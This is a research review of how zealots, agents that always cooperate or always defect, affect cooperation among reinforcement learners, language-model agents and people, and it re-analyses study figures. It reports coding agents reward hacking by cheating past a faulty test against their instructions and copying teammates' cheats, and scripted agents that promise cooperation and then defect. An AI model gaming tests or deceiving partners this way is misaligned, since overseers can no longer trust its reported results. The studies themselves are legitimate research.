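Cooperation in the stag hunt is fragile in its own way, since it depends on the partner being reliable enough. *The Price of Paranoia* (Ganguly, Jonnalagadda and colleagues, 2026) studies pairs of learners whose exploration makes each look unreliable to the other. If this pushes cooperation below the tipping point, standard learners fall into mutual defection and do not recover. Making them averse to risky payoffs is counterproductive, because cooperating is the riskier action. Calling the collapse "irreversible" assumes that the partner also stays below the tipping point. With a zealous cooperator as partner, cooperating would again give the learner the higher payoff.

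The proposed remedy for noise is to have a learner take smaller steps when its partner is unpredictable. The learner multiplies each update by 1/(1 + βσ²), where β sets its caution and σ² is p(1 − p), with p its running estimate of how often the partner cooperates. Under severe noise, learners using this rule kept cooperating almost all the time, while cooperation among standard learners collapsed. However, the rule offers little protection against a zealous defector. Because this partner always defects, p and σ² both approach zero, and the learner soon updates at full speed.

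## Groups of language model agents

A language model agent is a program that uses a language model, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, to choose its actions. For each decision in a repeated game, the program sends the model the rules, a description of the agent's role and some record of earlier rounds. The model's weights, the numbers set by training, normally stay the same throughout the game, so the agent's behaviour changes only because the text sent to the model changes.

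An agent can lose what it picks up in this way when the text is removed. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave coding agents a problem with a faulty test that they could pass only by cheating, which their instructions forbade. After seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, agents cheated again on a second problem 70% of the time if the conversation continued, compared with 32% for agents that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. The designer's choice of what to include in the text, such as past moves, partners' names or a diary, therefore determines much of how agents adapt, as an update rule does in a mathematical model.

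### Five extremists among 104 agents

*When Extremists Enter LLM Societies* places 104 agents on a network with an average of six neighbours each. Every agent plays a prisoner's dilemma with each neighbour for five rounds, with payoffs R = 3, S = 0, T = 5 and P = 1. Five of the agents are extremists, prompted to exploit trust and never forgive. The prompt lets them cooperate if doing so creates a chance of higher payoffs later, so they are not guaranteed to act as zealots, but they defected in all 25 decisions printed in the study.

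The published cooperation rate covers all 104 agents, including the five extremists. If the extremists always defect and have an average number of neighbours, the cooperation rate among the other 99 agents is the published rate multiplied by 104/99. The fall in cooperation can then be divided into the part due to the extremists' own defections and the part due to the other agents' reaction.

| | GPT-5.5 | GLM-4.7 |
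|---|---|---|
| Total cooperation without extremists | 95.4% | 77.9% |
| Total cooperation with five extremists | 83.0% | 65.4% |
| Fall, in percentage points | 12.4 | 12.5 |
| Due to the extremists' own defections | 4.6 | 3.7 |
| Due to the others' reaction | 7.8 | 8.8 |
| Adaptive cooperation rate x with extremists | 87.2% | 68.7% |

About two thirds of the fall is a reaction, although extremists make up less than 5% of the population.

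Retaliation against extremists can explain only part of the fall in x. Agents could retaliate, since they know which neighbour they are playing and see the last three rounds with that neighbour. But only about 4.9% of an ordinary agent's games are against extremists, so never cooperating in those games would lower x by at most 4.6 points with GPT-5.5 and 3.8 with GLM-4.7. The actual falls are 8.2 and 9.2 points, so ordinary agents must also have cooperated less with one another.

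The results for DeepSeek-V4-Flash are stronger evidence of this spillover. Its average payoff with extremists was 1.538, more than 30% below the level without them, a loss of at least 0.66 per action. Extremists take part in only about 9% of games. Even if both players earned 1 in all of those games, the average would fall by only about 0.11, so more than four fifths of the loss must come from games between ordinary agents.

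The agents' memory is a likely cause. After each round, an ordinary agent summarises all its games in at most two sentences, and the prompt asks it to focus on whether cooperation or defection feels safer. After the last round, one agent that had played an extremist wrote that cooperation "feels unsafe due to the high risk of exploitation". An agent sees its earlier summaries when it next plays each neighbour, so a bad experience with an extremist can affect all its games. The effect is similar in a reinforcement learner that uses one set of estimates for all its partners. Keeping a separate memory for each neighbour might limit the damage to games with extremists.

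The design cannot show whether agents copied the extremists or reacted to payoffs, because an agent would defect whether it was imitating an extremist, retaliating or protecting its earnings. Some agents did none of these consistently. In one printed exchange, an agent defected in round 2, cooperated in rounds 3 and 4 to restart cooperation, and gave up in round 5. The results are averages of three runs, reported without error margins. The dilemma always had five extremists, so the results do not show how the damage grows with their number.

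### Agents that promise to cooperate and then defect

El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026), in *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, studied a stag hunt with four players, each running on a different model. If all four hunt the stag, each earns 10. Otherwise, those who hunt a hare earn 3 and those who hunt the stag earn nothing. Before choosing, every player sends the others one word. In some games, one or two players were zealous defectors, scripts that always lied by sending "stag" and then hunting a hare.

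The table shows how often the remaining players hunted the stag, averaged over 20 games.

| Deceivers | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 91% | 86% | 86% | 85% | 89% |
| One | 98% | 43% | 43% | 27% | 38% | 50% |
| Two | 100% | 23% | 30% | 30% | 33% | 43% |

With one deceiver, an average of 38% of the remaining agents cooperate from round 2 on, after the betrayal. With two deceivers, the average is 29%. El Mir and colleagues write that about half keep cooperating after the betrayal, but their 50% average includes round 1, when nobody had yet been betrayed.

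The 38% is an average over models that behaved very differently. With one deceiver, Mixtral and DeepSeek-V3 always switched to hunting hares for the rest of the game. All the later cooperation therefore came from Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.3, which must have hunted the stag about 80% of the time. Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.3 earned 0.45 per round, compared with 2.42 for the models that switched. The models mostly behaved the same way when El Mir and colleagues changed the group, but GPT-4o always switched in groups of four and usually did not in groups of five or six.

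The hunt needs all four players, so the critical mass of zealous defectors is one. The models that gave up were following their payoffs, since hunting the stag could no longer succeed. The experiment therefore measures how long agents keep trying to cooperate after it can no longer succeed, and cannot show whether they would keep up cooperation that was still worthwhile.

Restricting whose messages each agent could see also reduced cooperation, even without a deceiver, but only when the agents knew about the restriction. In the ring network, each agent saw messages from two neighbours. In the star network, one central agent saw every message and the others saw only that agent's messages.

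| Who hears whom | Stag hunting when told | When not told |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone hears everyone | 82% | 100% |
| Ring | 35% | 100% |
| Star | 24% | 88% |

El Mir and colleagues conclude that agents stop cooperating because they reason about hidden messages, and that losing information does not matter in itself. However, the prompts that told agents about the restriction differed in other ways from those that did not. The first set also included the question "Is it safe to cooperate?" The second set omitted the number of players, and its game history left out players the agent could not hear. Even when all agents could hear each other, cooperation was 18 points higher with the second set, so wording explains at least part of the effect.

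Arranging the players in a star had already lowered the rate of stag hunting to 24% without any deceiver. Adding one deceiver at the edge did no visible extra damage, as the others hunted the stag 28% of the time. With the deceiver at the centre, the rate fell to 13%, because the others heard only from the deceiver.

### Steadfast cooperators

Most experiments add defectors, but Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, told some agents to be steadfast cooperators and reported the other agents' results separately. Five agents, all running on the same model, played ten-round prisoner's dilemmas in pairs, with the same payoffs as in the extremist study. They could remember moves within a match but could not recognise a partner from an earlier match. Steadfast cooperators made up 0%, 40% or 100% of the group. The 100% groups contain no other agents, so the effect on others is the difference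 between the 0% and 40% groups.

| Model | Type | Change in the others' cooperation, 0% to 40% steadfast |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Reasoning | +14.2 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 (7B) | Reasoning | +11.8 points |
| Olmo-3-7B | Reasoning | +0.9 points |
| Gemma-3-12B | Instruction-tuned | −8.9 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Instruction-tuned | −11.5 points |

Jung and colleagues conclude that steadfast cooperators improve the behaviour of reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering, but not of instruction-tuned models. The evidence for this difference is at most suggestive, because they tested only five models, all far smaller than the leading ones, and Olmo's behaviour barely changed.

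The steadfast agents also differed from strict zealots, because their prompt told them to answer defection with a mild, temporary punishment, such as defecting for one round, and then to cooperate again. Against a zealous cooperator, always defecting earns 50 over ten rounds, compared with 30 for cooperating. Against a partner that defects for one round after each exploitation and then cooperates again, always defecting earns alternately 5 and 1, or 30 in total, so it has no advantage over cooperating. The steadfast agents did cooperate less in mixed groups than in groups of only steadfast agents, by 3.5 points with Qwen and 23.5 with Gemma.

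The ordinary Qwen agents may have cooperated more only with steadfast partners, and not with one another. In the mixed groups, half of an ordinary agent's matches were against steadfast partners. If it cooperated 28 points more in those matches and no more in the rest, its average would rise by the same 14 points. Jung and colleagues do not report cooperation separately for the two kinds of match.

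Adding one sentence to the prompt also changed the outcome. In their written reasoning, Qwen agents often compared only the current round's payoffs, which are always higher for defecting. Jung and colleagues added a reminder that the best move in one round may not give the highest total. In the mixed groups, Qwen agents then cooperated more and first defected later, while Llama agents changed little. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) proposes testing for such effects systematically by varying the agents' personas, instructions and memory format while keeping a ten-round prisoner's dilemma fixed.

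*Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies strict zealous cooperators in groups of ten agents. Each agent decides what share of its wealth to put into a common pool, which is tripled and then divided equally. Zero, one or two of the ten are bots that always give everything, and the results exclude the bots' own contributions. Without bots, contributions began at about 55% of wealth and fell by roughly 3 percentage points per round. One bot almost stopped the decline, and with two bots, contributions rose by about 1 point per round.

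The payoff effect may have contributed to the rise, even though the rise looks like copying. Each token returns only 0.3 to its giver in the same round, whatever the bots do. But wealth carries over from round to round, and the other players give away part of what they receive. If the ordinary agents among them keep giving 55%, a token given early returns about 1.6 within two further rounds without bots and 1.9 with two bots, so giving early can be profitable, and more so with bots.

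Hu and colleagues also asked each agent what it expected the others to give. With two bots present, agents underestimated the others by a further 5.0 points, and their own gifts fell by 4.1 points relative to what they expected from the others. Hu and colleagues interpret the second shift as free-riding, but the two shifts would add up to about the same total even if no agent had become more selfish. Without bots, the average agent gives exactly as much as the average of the others. When two of the nine others give 100% and everyone else gives 60%, the average agent gives 8.9 points less than the average of the others, close to the reported total of 9.1.

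After ten rounds, Hu and colleagues moved each agent to a single game with nine strangers and no bots. The agent kept only its last summary of its beliefs. The zealot bots had changed agents' behaviour in the earlier rounds, but that contact had no significant overall effect on how much agents gave in the new game.

### How much language models copy

Two studies outside social dilemmas separate copying from payoffs more clearly. Vaid showed agents identical cheats and changed only the label. Adding one line saying that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. When an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat, 34% of agents still cheated, compared with 7% of agents working alone. Approval therefore strongly affects copying, but agents also copy cheats that have just been rejected. Seeing the cheat also gave agents working code, which seeing a defection in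 a prisoner's dilemma does not. Models differed widely, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

*Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026) describes a search task on a network in which language model agents copied others 77% of the time and people did so 54% of the time. The models' copying was also the least closely related to payoff of any group tested. This resembles low selection strength in evolutionary game theory, the condition under which zealots of either kind have the most influence. It is not yet known whether the same models copy as readily when cooperation has a cost.

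### Are language models zealots themselves?

A model that cooperates regardless of what it earns is a zealot, even if an experiment counts it as adaptive. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, using a collective-risk game. Six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 units to a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool falls short of 120 units, everyone loses their remaining units with probability p. Each player's fair share is 20 units, or 2 per round.

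When all six players were copies of the same model, four of the five models contributed about a fair share at every positive level of risk. The fifth, Grok 4.20, contributed far more. People in the original experiment were more sensitive to the risk. Their groups reached the target in half of the games at a 90% risk and in none at 10%. Four models also contributed when the risk was zero and contributing could achieve nothing. Several correctly identified which strategy paid better at a given risk but hardly changed their own contributions.

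A model that ignores the stakes may still respond to other players. Huynh and colleagues also had each model play with five scripted partners that always gave 0 or always gave 4. The best response in both cases is to give nothing, because the target is out of reach in the first and certain to be met in the second. The table shows separately what the models gave before and after the outcome was settled.

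| Model | Given at zero risk, among copies | Partners give 0: before / after | Partners give 4: before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 7.7 / 0.1 | 14.2 / 1.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 13.6 / 0.2 | 10.9 / 0.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 8.5 / 0.0 | 4.5 / 0.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 17.8 / 12.1 | 12.3 / 8.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 19.6 / 11.1 | 16.7 / 16.2 |

A player that gives 2 units every round has given 12 by the time the group is certain to reach or miss the target. Gemini gives about that much whether its partners are generous or give nothing, so it behaves much like a zealot until further giving is pointless. Claude gives more than 12 with generous partners and less with partners that give nothing, as an agent that copies or reciprocates would. GPT-5.6 Luna gives least when its partners are generous, which is consistent with responding to payoffs but not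 with copying. Grok comes closest to a zealous cooperator, since it keeps giving heavily after the target is safe. Arithmetic mistakes may explain some of these late contributions, because the prompt does not show the running total.

For four of the five models, the type of partner explained 69% to 92% of the variation in contributions across these scripted games, while risk and its interaction with partner type explained at most 5%. Most of these models therefore adapted to other players but contributed nearly the same amount when the risk changed.

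Even this fixed behavior depends on the prompt. Replacing words such as "disaster" with neutral ones changed little at zero risk. But when Huynh and colleagues also told the models that only their own final payoff mattered, contributions at zero risk fell to 0.3 units for Claude, 1.4 for Gemini and 4.8 for Qwen, while Grok still gave 36.7.

The other models in a group can matter as much. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026), five copies of Qwen Plus gave nothing to a public pool when they could not communicate, as five zealous defectors would, but cooperated 62% of the time when they could. In groups of one Qwen and four Claude agents, which could also communicate, cooperation was 99.5% over 20 rounds, so Qwen must have contributed almost every time. Groups that contained both Qwen and Grok, another model that seldom gave when alone, drifted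 towards giving less. Each set-up had only five runs, and any positive contribution counted as cooperation.

### What fixed models would do in other games

In the earlier stag hunt with 20 zealous defectors among 100 agents, 50 of the other 80 (62.5%) must cooperate before cooperating becomes the better choice. If 30 of those 80 are language models that always cooperate, only 20 of the remaining 50 (40%) must join them. Unrecognised zealous cooperators would make the population look more resilient than its adaptive members are. *Indirect tipping* (2026) finds critical masses in populations of language model agents and shows that passing through an intermediate convention can lower the number of committed agents needed to overturn an established one.

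In the snowdrift game, the same 30 models would not change the overall cooperation rate. Only 20 of the 50 adaptive agents would cooperate, offsetting the models and keeping cooperation among all 80 at 62.5%. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the models would raise the others' cooperation only if the others copied them. If the models were scattered over a lattice, defectors could keep exploiting them. In repeated games, the models would reward partners that always defect. A model that ignores payoffs but follows its partners would act more like a voter than a zealot, and cooperating or defecting zealots could easily sway it.

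Huynh and colleagues' mixed groups show some of these effects. As the number of Grok players rose from one to five, most other models gave less, and GPT-5.6 Luna gave only 10.5 units when it played with five Grok players. Groups that aimed for exactly the fair share were fragile. Six Gemini players always reached the target, but five Gemini players and one Qwen3-235B player reached it in only 11 of 30 games, because Qwen often gave nothing in the last round.

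A population can adapt even when its individual agents do not, if users replace low-earning models with higher-earning ones. Huynh and colleagues modelled this replacement by applying the Fermi rule, with β = 1, to the payoffs from their games. In a population of six, which is a single group, selection favoured Qwen, the model that gave least relative to its partners. At a 90% risk, groups would then reach the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% if users picked models at random. In a population of 30 with randomly formed groups, selection instead favoured Gemini at moderate and high risk, so replacing models could erode cooperation or sustain it.

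## People playing with programmed partners

Experimenters can program computer players to act as perfect zealots and can choose how many of them people meet. The people are then the adaptive agents. They may copy the zealots, take advantage of them, or reciprocate by cooperating with cooperators and defecting against defectors.

### Partners that always cooperate

Shen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond a binary theorizing of prosociality*, had 122 students in Kunming, China, play 90 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma for money, with a new partner in each round. The payoffs were R = 2, S = −2, T = 4 and P = 0, so defecting always earned 2 more than cooperating. In some blocks of 15 rounds, the students played one another. In others, every partner was a program that always cooperated. The students were told either nothing about these partners or that the player they faced always cooperated,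 but not that they were playing a machine. Another 120 students were told that their partner was a bot that always cooperated and could not receive any money from them.

Shen and colleagues repeated the experiment with other students and a smaller benefit from cooperation (R = 1, S = −2, T = 3, P = 0).

| Partner, and what participants knew | Cooperation | With the smaller benefit |
|---|---|---|
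| Other participants | 14.3% | 8.4% |
| Zealous cooperator, not told | 31.3% | 24.2% |
| Zealous cooperator, told it always cooperates | 32.8% | 27.2% |
| Zealous cooperator, told it is a bot that earns nothing | 17.3% | 11.0% |

The different instructions are meant to separate two explanations of why people cooperate when defecting pays more. They may care about the other player, or they may not have understood that defecting always earns more. Cooperation fell from 32.8% when the students took the zealots for people to 17.3% when the partner was a bot that could not earn money. Confusion should not depend on whether anyone benefits from cooperation, so concern for others seems to matter. But the students who still cooperated with the bot gave up money without helping anyone. Confusion or habit could explain this remaining cooperation, which is about half of the original rate.

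The last treatment changed two things at once, which weakens the comparison. Students may have cooperated less because nobody would benefit or because they disliked cooperating with a machine. A bot whose earnings went to another person would separate these reasons.

Concern for others did not stop most students from taking advantage of the zealots. About two thirds of all choices against the undisclosed zealots were defections. A questionnaire at the end of the experiment sorted participants by how much they valued other people's earnings. Participants classed as prosocial cooperated in 19% of rounds with other participants and in 48% of rounds with partners they knew would always cooperate. Those classed as individualistic cooperated in 8% and 17%, respectively.

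In these treatments, students met either only zealots or none, so the results show how people treat zealots but not whether zealots make people treat one another better. Shen and colleagues therefore ran further sessions in which 480 students met both zealots and other participants. In the version with disclosure, a message identified each zealot.

| Zealots' share of partners | Not told: cooperation with all partners | Told: with other participants | Told: with zealots |
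|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 11.0% | 13.3% | 27.6% |
| 35% | 13.8% | 15.8% | 24.7% |
| 50% | 17.3% | 17.2% | 24.0% |
| 75% | 20.7% | 19.1% | 25.2% |

When students could recognise zealots, most of the additional cooperation went to the zealots. Students cooperated with other students about as often as in the game without zealots (14.3%) when a quarter of partners were zealots, and only 19.1% of the time when three quarters were. At 19.1%, both students in a pair would cooperate about 4% of the time, compared with 2% without zealots.

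Undisclosed zealots may even have reduced cooperation when they were few. At a share of 25%, cooperation was 11.0%, down from 14.3%, a drop that Shen and colleagues found statistically significant. But the two figures come from different groups of students, so the drop needs to be confirmed in a single group.

### Programmed neighbours and group members

In an earlier experiment, *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, Suri and Watts (2011) placed zealots of both kinds on networks. They recruited people online to fill networks of 24 positions, each linked to five others. In each of ten rounds, players received 10 points and decided how many to contribute to a pool that benefited themselves and their neighbours. They then saw what each neighbour had contributed. In some games, unknown to the players, programs occupied four of the positions and contributed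 either everything or nothing.

The other players gave more when the zealot programs gave everything and less when the programs gave nothing. In these games, almost every player had exactly one program as a neighbour. Suri and Watts then placed four programs that gave everything in two adjacent pairs, so that some players had two as neighbours and others had none. Players with two gave more than players with none, but less than players with only one had given in the earlier games. Suri and Watts infer that too many unconditional cooperators invite free-riding.

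Generosity did not spread through the network either. Players two steps away from the programs gave slightly less than players in the same positions in games without programs. This is evidence against models in which each new cooperator becomes a role model for its own neighbours. Contributions also did not differ significantly with the shape of the network, whether it consisted of four separate groups or of random links, although tightly knit clusters protect cooperation in the lattice models discussed earlier.

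People can reciprocate a zealot's behavior only if they notice it. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) put three people in a group with one bot for ten rounds of a similar game. The bot always gave all of its 100 tokens, always gave nothing, or matched the group's previous average. Participants saw only the group's total. Their contributions started at 40 to 50 tokens and fell to between 30 and 40, with no significant difference between the three bots. Describing the bot as an AI or as a human also made no detectable difference, and the researchers could rule out an average effect larger than 5 tokens.

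This is weaker evidence about zealots than about labels. With 236 participants in groups of three, each kind of bot appeared in only about 26 groups. The statistical model also holds constant what the others gave in the previous round. If that includes the bot's contribution, the model removes the main way a zealot would influence the group. Participants gave only about 0.14 tokens more for each additional token the others contributed. If that figure refers to the average of the other three members, replacing a bot that gives nothing with one that gives everything would raise a person's next contribution by about 5 tokens.

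### Following a programmed majority

People may also follow a crowd even when doing the opposite earns more. Verginer, Vaccario and Ronzani (2025) tested this in *Irrational herding persists in human-bot interactions* with 1,997 people in the United Kingdom, who each played 11 rounds against 20 bots. The game was a snowdrift game with payoffs R = 6, S = 4, T = 10 and P = 0, so cooperating earned more as long as fewer than half of the others cooperated. The bots were scripted so that, whatever the participant did, 10% of them cooperated in the first round, 50% in the sixth and 90% in the last. The screen called the opponents "bots" for about half the participants and "players" for the rest.

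When half the bots cooperated, cooperating and defecting earned the same, and people cooperated 63.9% of the time. When 90% of the bots cooperated, 51.7% of people still did, although they could expect 5.8 points from cooperating and 9 from defecting. Knowing that the opponents were bots changed participants' beliefs about the opponents' strategies but changed cooperation by only about one percentage point.

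Verginer and colleagues classed 30% of participants as herders because they cooperated more often after most bots had begun to cooperate than before. Another 50% cooperated less often, and 20% did not change. The researchers compare the 30% with a theoretical prediction of zero, but with five rounds before the switch and five after, a person who tossed a coin in every round would have a 38% chance of being classed as a herder. Some of the herding is probably real, since the herders cooperated 91% of the time in response to the largest majority, whereas coin-tossers classed as herders would have cooperated only about two thirds of the time in the later rounds.

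The average response is more informative than the classification. In the study's regression, raising the bots' cooperation from zero to 100% lowers people's cooperation by about 26 percentage points when people know about the bots and 30 when they do not. Like the students in Ibuka and colleagues' vaccination game, people partly offset what others did. By a rough calculation from these figures, about 61% of people would cooperate in a large population without zealots. If a fifth of the population were zealous cooperators, the rate among the others would fall to 59%, and if a fifth were zealous defectors, it would rise to 64%. Agents that followed payoffs exactly would go from 50% to 37.5% with the zealous cooperators and to 62.5% with the zealous defectors.

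The way the researchers presented the game may have weakened the response. To make the best choice less obvious, they described the payoffs as a basic table plus a bonus for cooperators, and some participants may not have worked out that the minority earned more.

### What carries over to the next partner

Zealots could influence a population more widely if people who met them went on to treat others differently. *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions* (Harrell and Traeger, 2025) reports two experiments that tested this with 4,171 adults in the United States. Each participant played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with a program that always cooperated, always defected, chose at random or played tit-for-tat. Half the participants believed that this partner was a person. Everyone then played ten rounds with another participant.

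The table gives the results as odds ratios. An odds ratio of 2 means twice the odds of cooperating, which would raise a 50% chance to 67%. The first three rows compare each strategy with random play, and the last compares partners described as bots with partners described as people.

| First partner | With that partner: study 1, study 2 | With the next person: study 1, study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperated | 2.34, 2.62 | 1.86, 1.60 |
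| Played tit-for-tat | 2.53, 3.99 | 3.11, 1.93 |
| Always defected | 0.56, lower only in later rounds | lower only in later rounds in both |
| Described as a bot | 0.35, 0.52 | 0.48, 0.74 |

People reciprocated the behaviour of both kinds of zealot, then treated the next person similarly. The effect was about equally strong whether they thought the first partner was a bot or a human. Playing with a bot also reduced later cooperation, whatever the bot had done. Harrell and Traeger attribute part of this reduction to lower empathy. Participants in the second study reported less empathy towards a partner described as a bot, which partly explained how they treated the next person.

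The two effects of a cooperative bot nearly cancel each other. In the second study, they combine to multiply the odds of cooperating by 1.18 (1.60 × 0.74), which would raise a 50% chance of cooperating to only 54%. In the first study, the product is 0.89, so people who had played with an always-cooperating bot would treat the next person slightly worse than those who had played with a seemingly human partner that chose at random.

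The second study is the better guide to what would happen in a mixed population because it paired people regardless of their earlier experience. In the first study, both members of each new pair had previously had the same kind of partner, which may have reinforced the effects. Participants in the first study who had met a bot were also more likely to doubt that their next partner was human, a difference that disappeared in the second. In the second study, the benefit of an always-cooperating partner faded by the third round with the new person, and the benefit of a tit-for-tat partner faded by the fifth. The harm from an always-defecting partner appeared in the fourth round and lasted until the end of the game.

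As the rounds went by, people also became less cooperative towards a known bot that always cooperated than towards an apparent human who did the same. But they became more cooperative towards a known bot that always defected than towards an apparent human who did so. Harrell and Traeger suggest that participants were trying to coax the defecting bot into cooperating, or that they found selfishness easier to tolerate from a machine.

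### Language models as partners

Partners that can talk may avoid some of this exploitation. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, students exchanged messages with a new partner before each of ten prisoner's dilemmas. Some partners were GPT-4 agents with a cooperative, fair or selfish persona. The cooperative agents almost always cooperated, which makes them close to zealots. The fair agents considered both players' earnings but gave slightly more weight to their own. Only the fair agents received about as much cooperation as human partners did. The cooperative agents received about half a standard deviation less.

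People exploited the cooperative agents even though they rated them as more trustworthy, likeable and fair than human partners. Participants often agreed with these agents to cooperate, then broke the agreement more often than they did with humans. Participants' guesses about how often others had cooperated with these agents split between high and low values. They expected others to cooperate most with the fair agents, although those agents sometimes broke their own promises. The main results were the same when participants did not know whether a partner was a machine, which suggests that the agents' behaviour mattered more than being labelled as machines.

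The study does not establish that the occasional broken promises caused people to cooperate more. The personas also affected what the agents wrote, and fair agents reached agreements more often than cooperative ones. A stronger test would keep the messages the same and vary only how often the agent defected. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (2025) found that people exploited cooperative machines in only some of the countries it studied.

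The result seems to conflict with Shen and colleagues' finding that people cooperated more with zealots than with one another, but the comparison groups may explain the difference. Shen's students could not talk and cooperated with one another only 14% of the time, so a partner that always cooperated was far better than the human partners they were used to. Conversation usually raises cooperation among people, which leaves less room for a zealous cooperator to improve on a human partner.

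Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, found that people cooperated no less with an AI partner that responded to their actions than with another person. In a laboratory experiment, 234 people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas, most of them against GPT-5.2 and some against another person. Without conversation, people cooperated with the AI in 49% of rounds. A single chat before the game raised this to 84%, and chatting before every round raised it to 85%. With the same opportunity to chat, people cooperated with the AI about 8 percentage points more than with another person, though the gap was no longer statistically clear in the last three games.

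The AI usually started by cooperating, and its play most resembled tit-for-tat. The payoffs were R = 30, S = 0, T = 37 and P = 17. Over five rounds, the average length of a game, always cooperating with a tit-for-tat partner earns 150 and always defecting earns 105, while always defecting against a zealous cooperator earns 185. People who cooperated with the responsive AI were therefore also serving their own interests, whereas cooperating with a zealot means giving up money.

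Anwar and Georgalos estimate that among people who could chat before every round, 40% of those paired with the AI cooperated unconditionally, compared with 15% of those paired with a human. The 40% were not necessarily zealots, because the AI rarely defected first, so the experiment seldom showed how they would have responded if it had.

### People who refuse to defect first

In *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Mao, Dworkin and colleagues (2017) looked for steadfast cooperators among people instead of programming them. Their 94 participants each played up to 400 ten-round games over 20 weekdays, with a new random partner for each game and payoffs of R = 5, S = 1, T = 7 and P = 3. Jung and colleagues' *SODE* later adapted this design to language models.

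In a game of known length, players are tempted to defect in the last round, then in the second-to-last because they expect defection in the last, and so on. For about a week, players did defect earlier and earlier, but then this shift stopped. About 40% of the players, whom Mao and colleagues call resilient cooperators, never made a habit of defecting first, even though they earned less than the others. Unlike zealots, they stopped cooperating once their partner defected.

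In simulations, resilient cooperators had to make up about 10% of the population to stop defection from creeping all the way back to the first round. This threshold follows from the payoffs. If everyone except the resilient cooperators defects from the start, a player who waits until the last round to defect earns 52 rather than 34 against a resilient cooperator, and 28 rather than 30 against anyone else. Waiting gains 18 in the first case and loses 2 in the second, so it earns more on average if more than one partner in ten is a resilient cooperator.

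More generally, if the others start to defect in round r, waiting until the last round to defect is worthwhile when the share of resilient cooperators exceeds 1/(11 − r). At a share of 40%, waiting is worthwhile if the others start in round 8 or earlier, but not if they start in round 9. In the experiment, the other players' average first defection settled at about round 8.

Resilient cooperators protect cooperation by punishing early defection, so the 10% is a critical mass of reciprocators, much like the 20% in Anastassacos and colleagues' simulations. Zealous cooperators would have the opposite effect because always defecting earns the most against them, as in the earlier repeated games.

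### Copying, exploitation or answering in kind

Models in which a few zealous cooperators greatly increase cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma assume that people will copy partners who earn less than they do. Shen and colleagues' data can be used to test this assumption. For fifteen rounds, students who were not told about the zealots met only cooperators, so they had nobody else to copy. If they had copied at random, as under the Fermi rule at β = 0, half of the remaining defectors would have switched in each round and nearly everyone would soon have cooperated. Instead, cooperation rose only from 22% in the first round to 31% in the fifteenth.

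Students who defected saw that the zealot had earned 6 units less than they had, which may have discouraged them from copying it. But copying based on payoffs cannot easily explain why cooperation rose at all. At β = 1, with payoffs in the experiment's units, a defector would copy the zealot only about once in 400 rounds.

Other experiments provide limited evidence of copying. *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale* (2010) found no evidence that people on a lattice copied their best-paid neighbour. In *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments* (2012), people's choices matched their best-paid neighbour's previous action about 75% of the time. However, defection nearly always paid best, so anyone who defected for any reason would appear to be copying. Grujić and Lenaerts' experiment, mentioned earlier, remains the best evidence for copying. But showing people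 their neighbours' earnings did not change the overall level of cooperation, and the researchers note that seeing unequal earnings may have provoked an emotional response rather than copying.

The evidence that people exploit unconditional cooperators is stronger. Most students in Shen's experiment defected against partners that always cooperated, and Suri and Watts's players gave less when they had two such neighbours instead of one. GPT-4 agents with a cooperative persona also received less cooperation than humans did. But exploitation was never complete, so it is wrong to assume that everyone takes the better-paid action.

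The most broadly supported finding is that people reciprocate their partners' behaviour. In one-shot games, repeated games and networks, people cooperated more with zealous cooperators than with partners who cooperated less, and they cooperated less with zealous defectors. The exception is the snowdrift game, where most people who changed their behaviour moved away from the majority's choice.

Answering in kind and copying can be hard to tell apart when a study reports only an average, but they have different consequences. Someone who copies a zealot starts cooperating with everybody, including other adaptive agents, whereas someone who answers in kind may cooperate only with the zealot, as Shen's students mostly did when they could tell zealots from other participants. In that case, the mutual cooperation rate rises only if the behaviour carries over to other people. In Harrell and Traeger's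 second study, the effect of an always-cooperating partner carried over for just a few rounds.

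## How resilience and fragility are measured

Cooperation in the same experiment can look resilient or fragile depending on the measure. In El Mir and colleagues' stag hunt, a scripted defector replaced one of four language models. The share of rounds in which all four players hunted the stag fell from 77% to zero. The remaining models' rate of stag hunting fell only from 89% to 50%, but their average payoff fell from 8.0 to 1.5.

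Resilience is how well cooperation among adaptive agents withstands zealots and recovers from them. Fragility is how easily zealots can end that cooperation. The table defines seven measures, each covering only part of resilience and fragility.

| Measure | Definition | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in x | x without zealots minus x at a given z | Other values of z, and whom agents stopped cooperating with |
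| Fall in the mutual cooperation rate | The same difference for the share of adaptive pairs in which both cooperate | Changes in games against zealots |
| Adaptive agents' payoff | Their average earnings per game, leaving out what zealots earn | Whether a change comes from their own behaviour or the zealots' |
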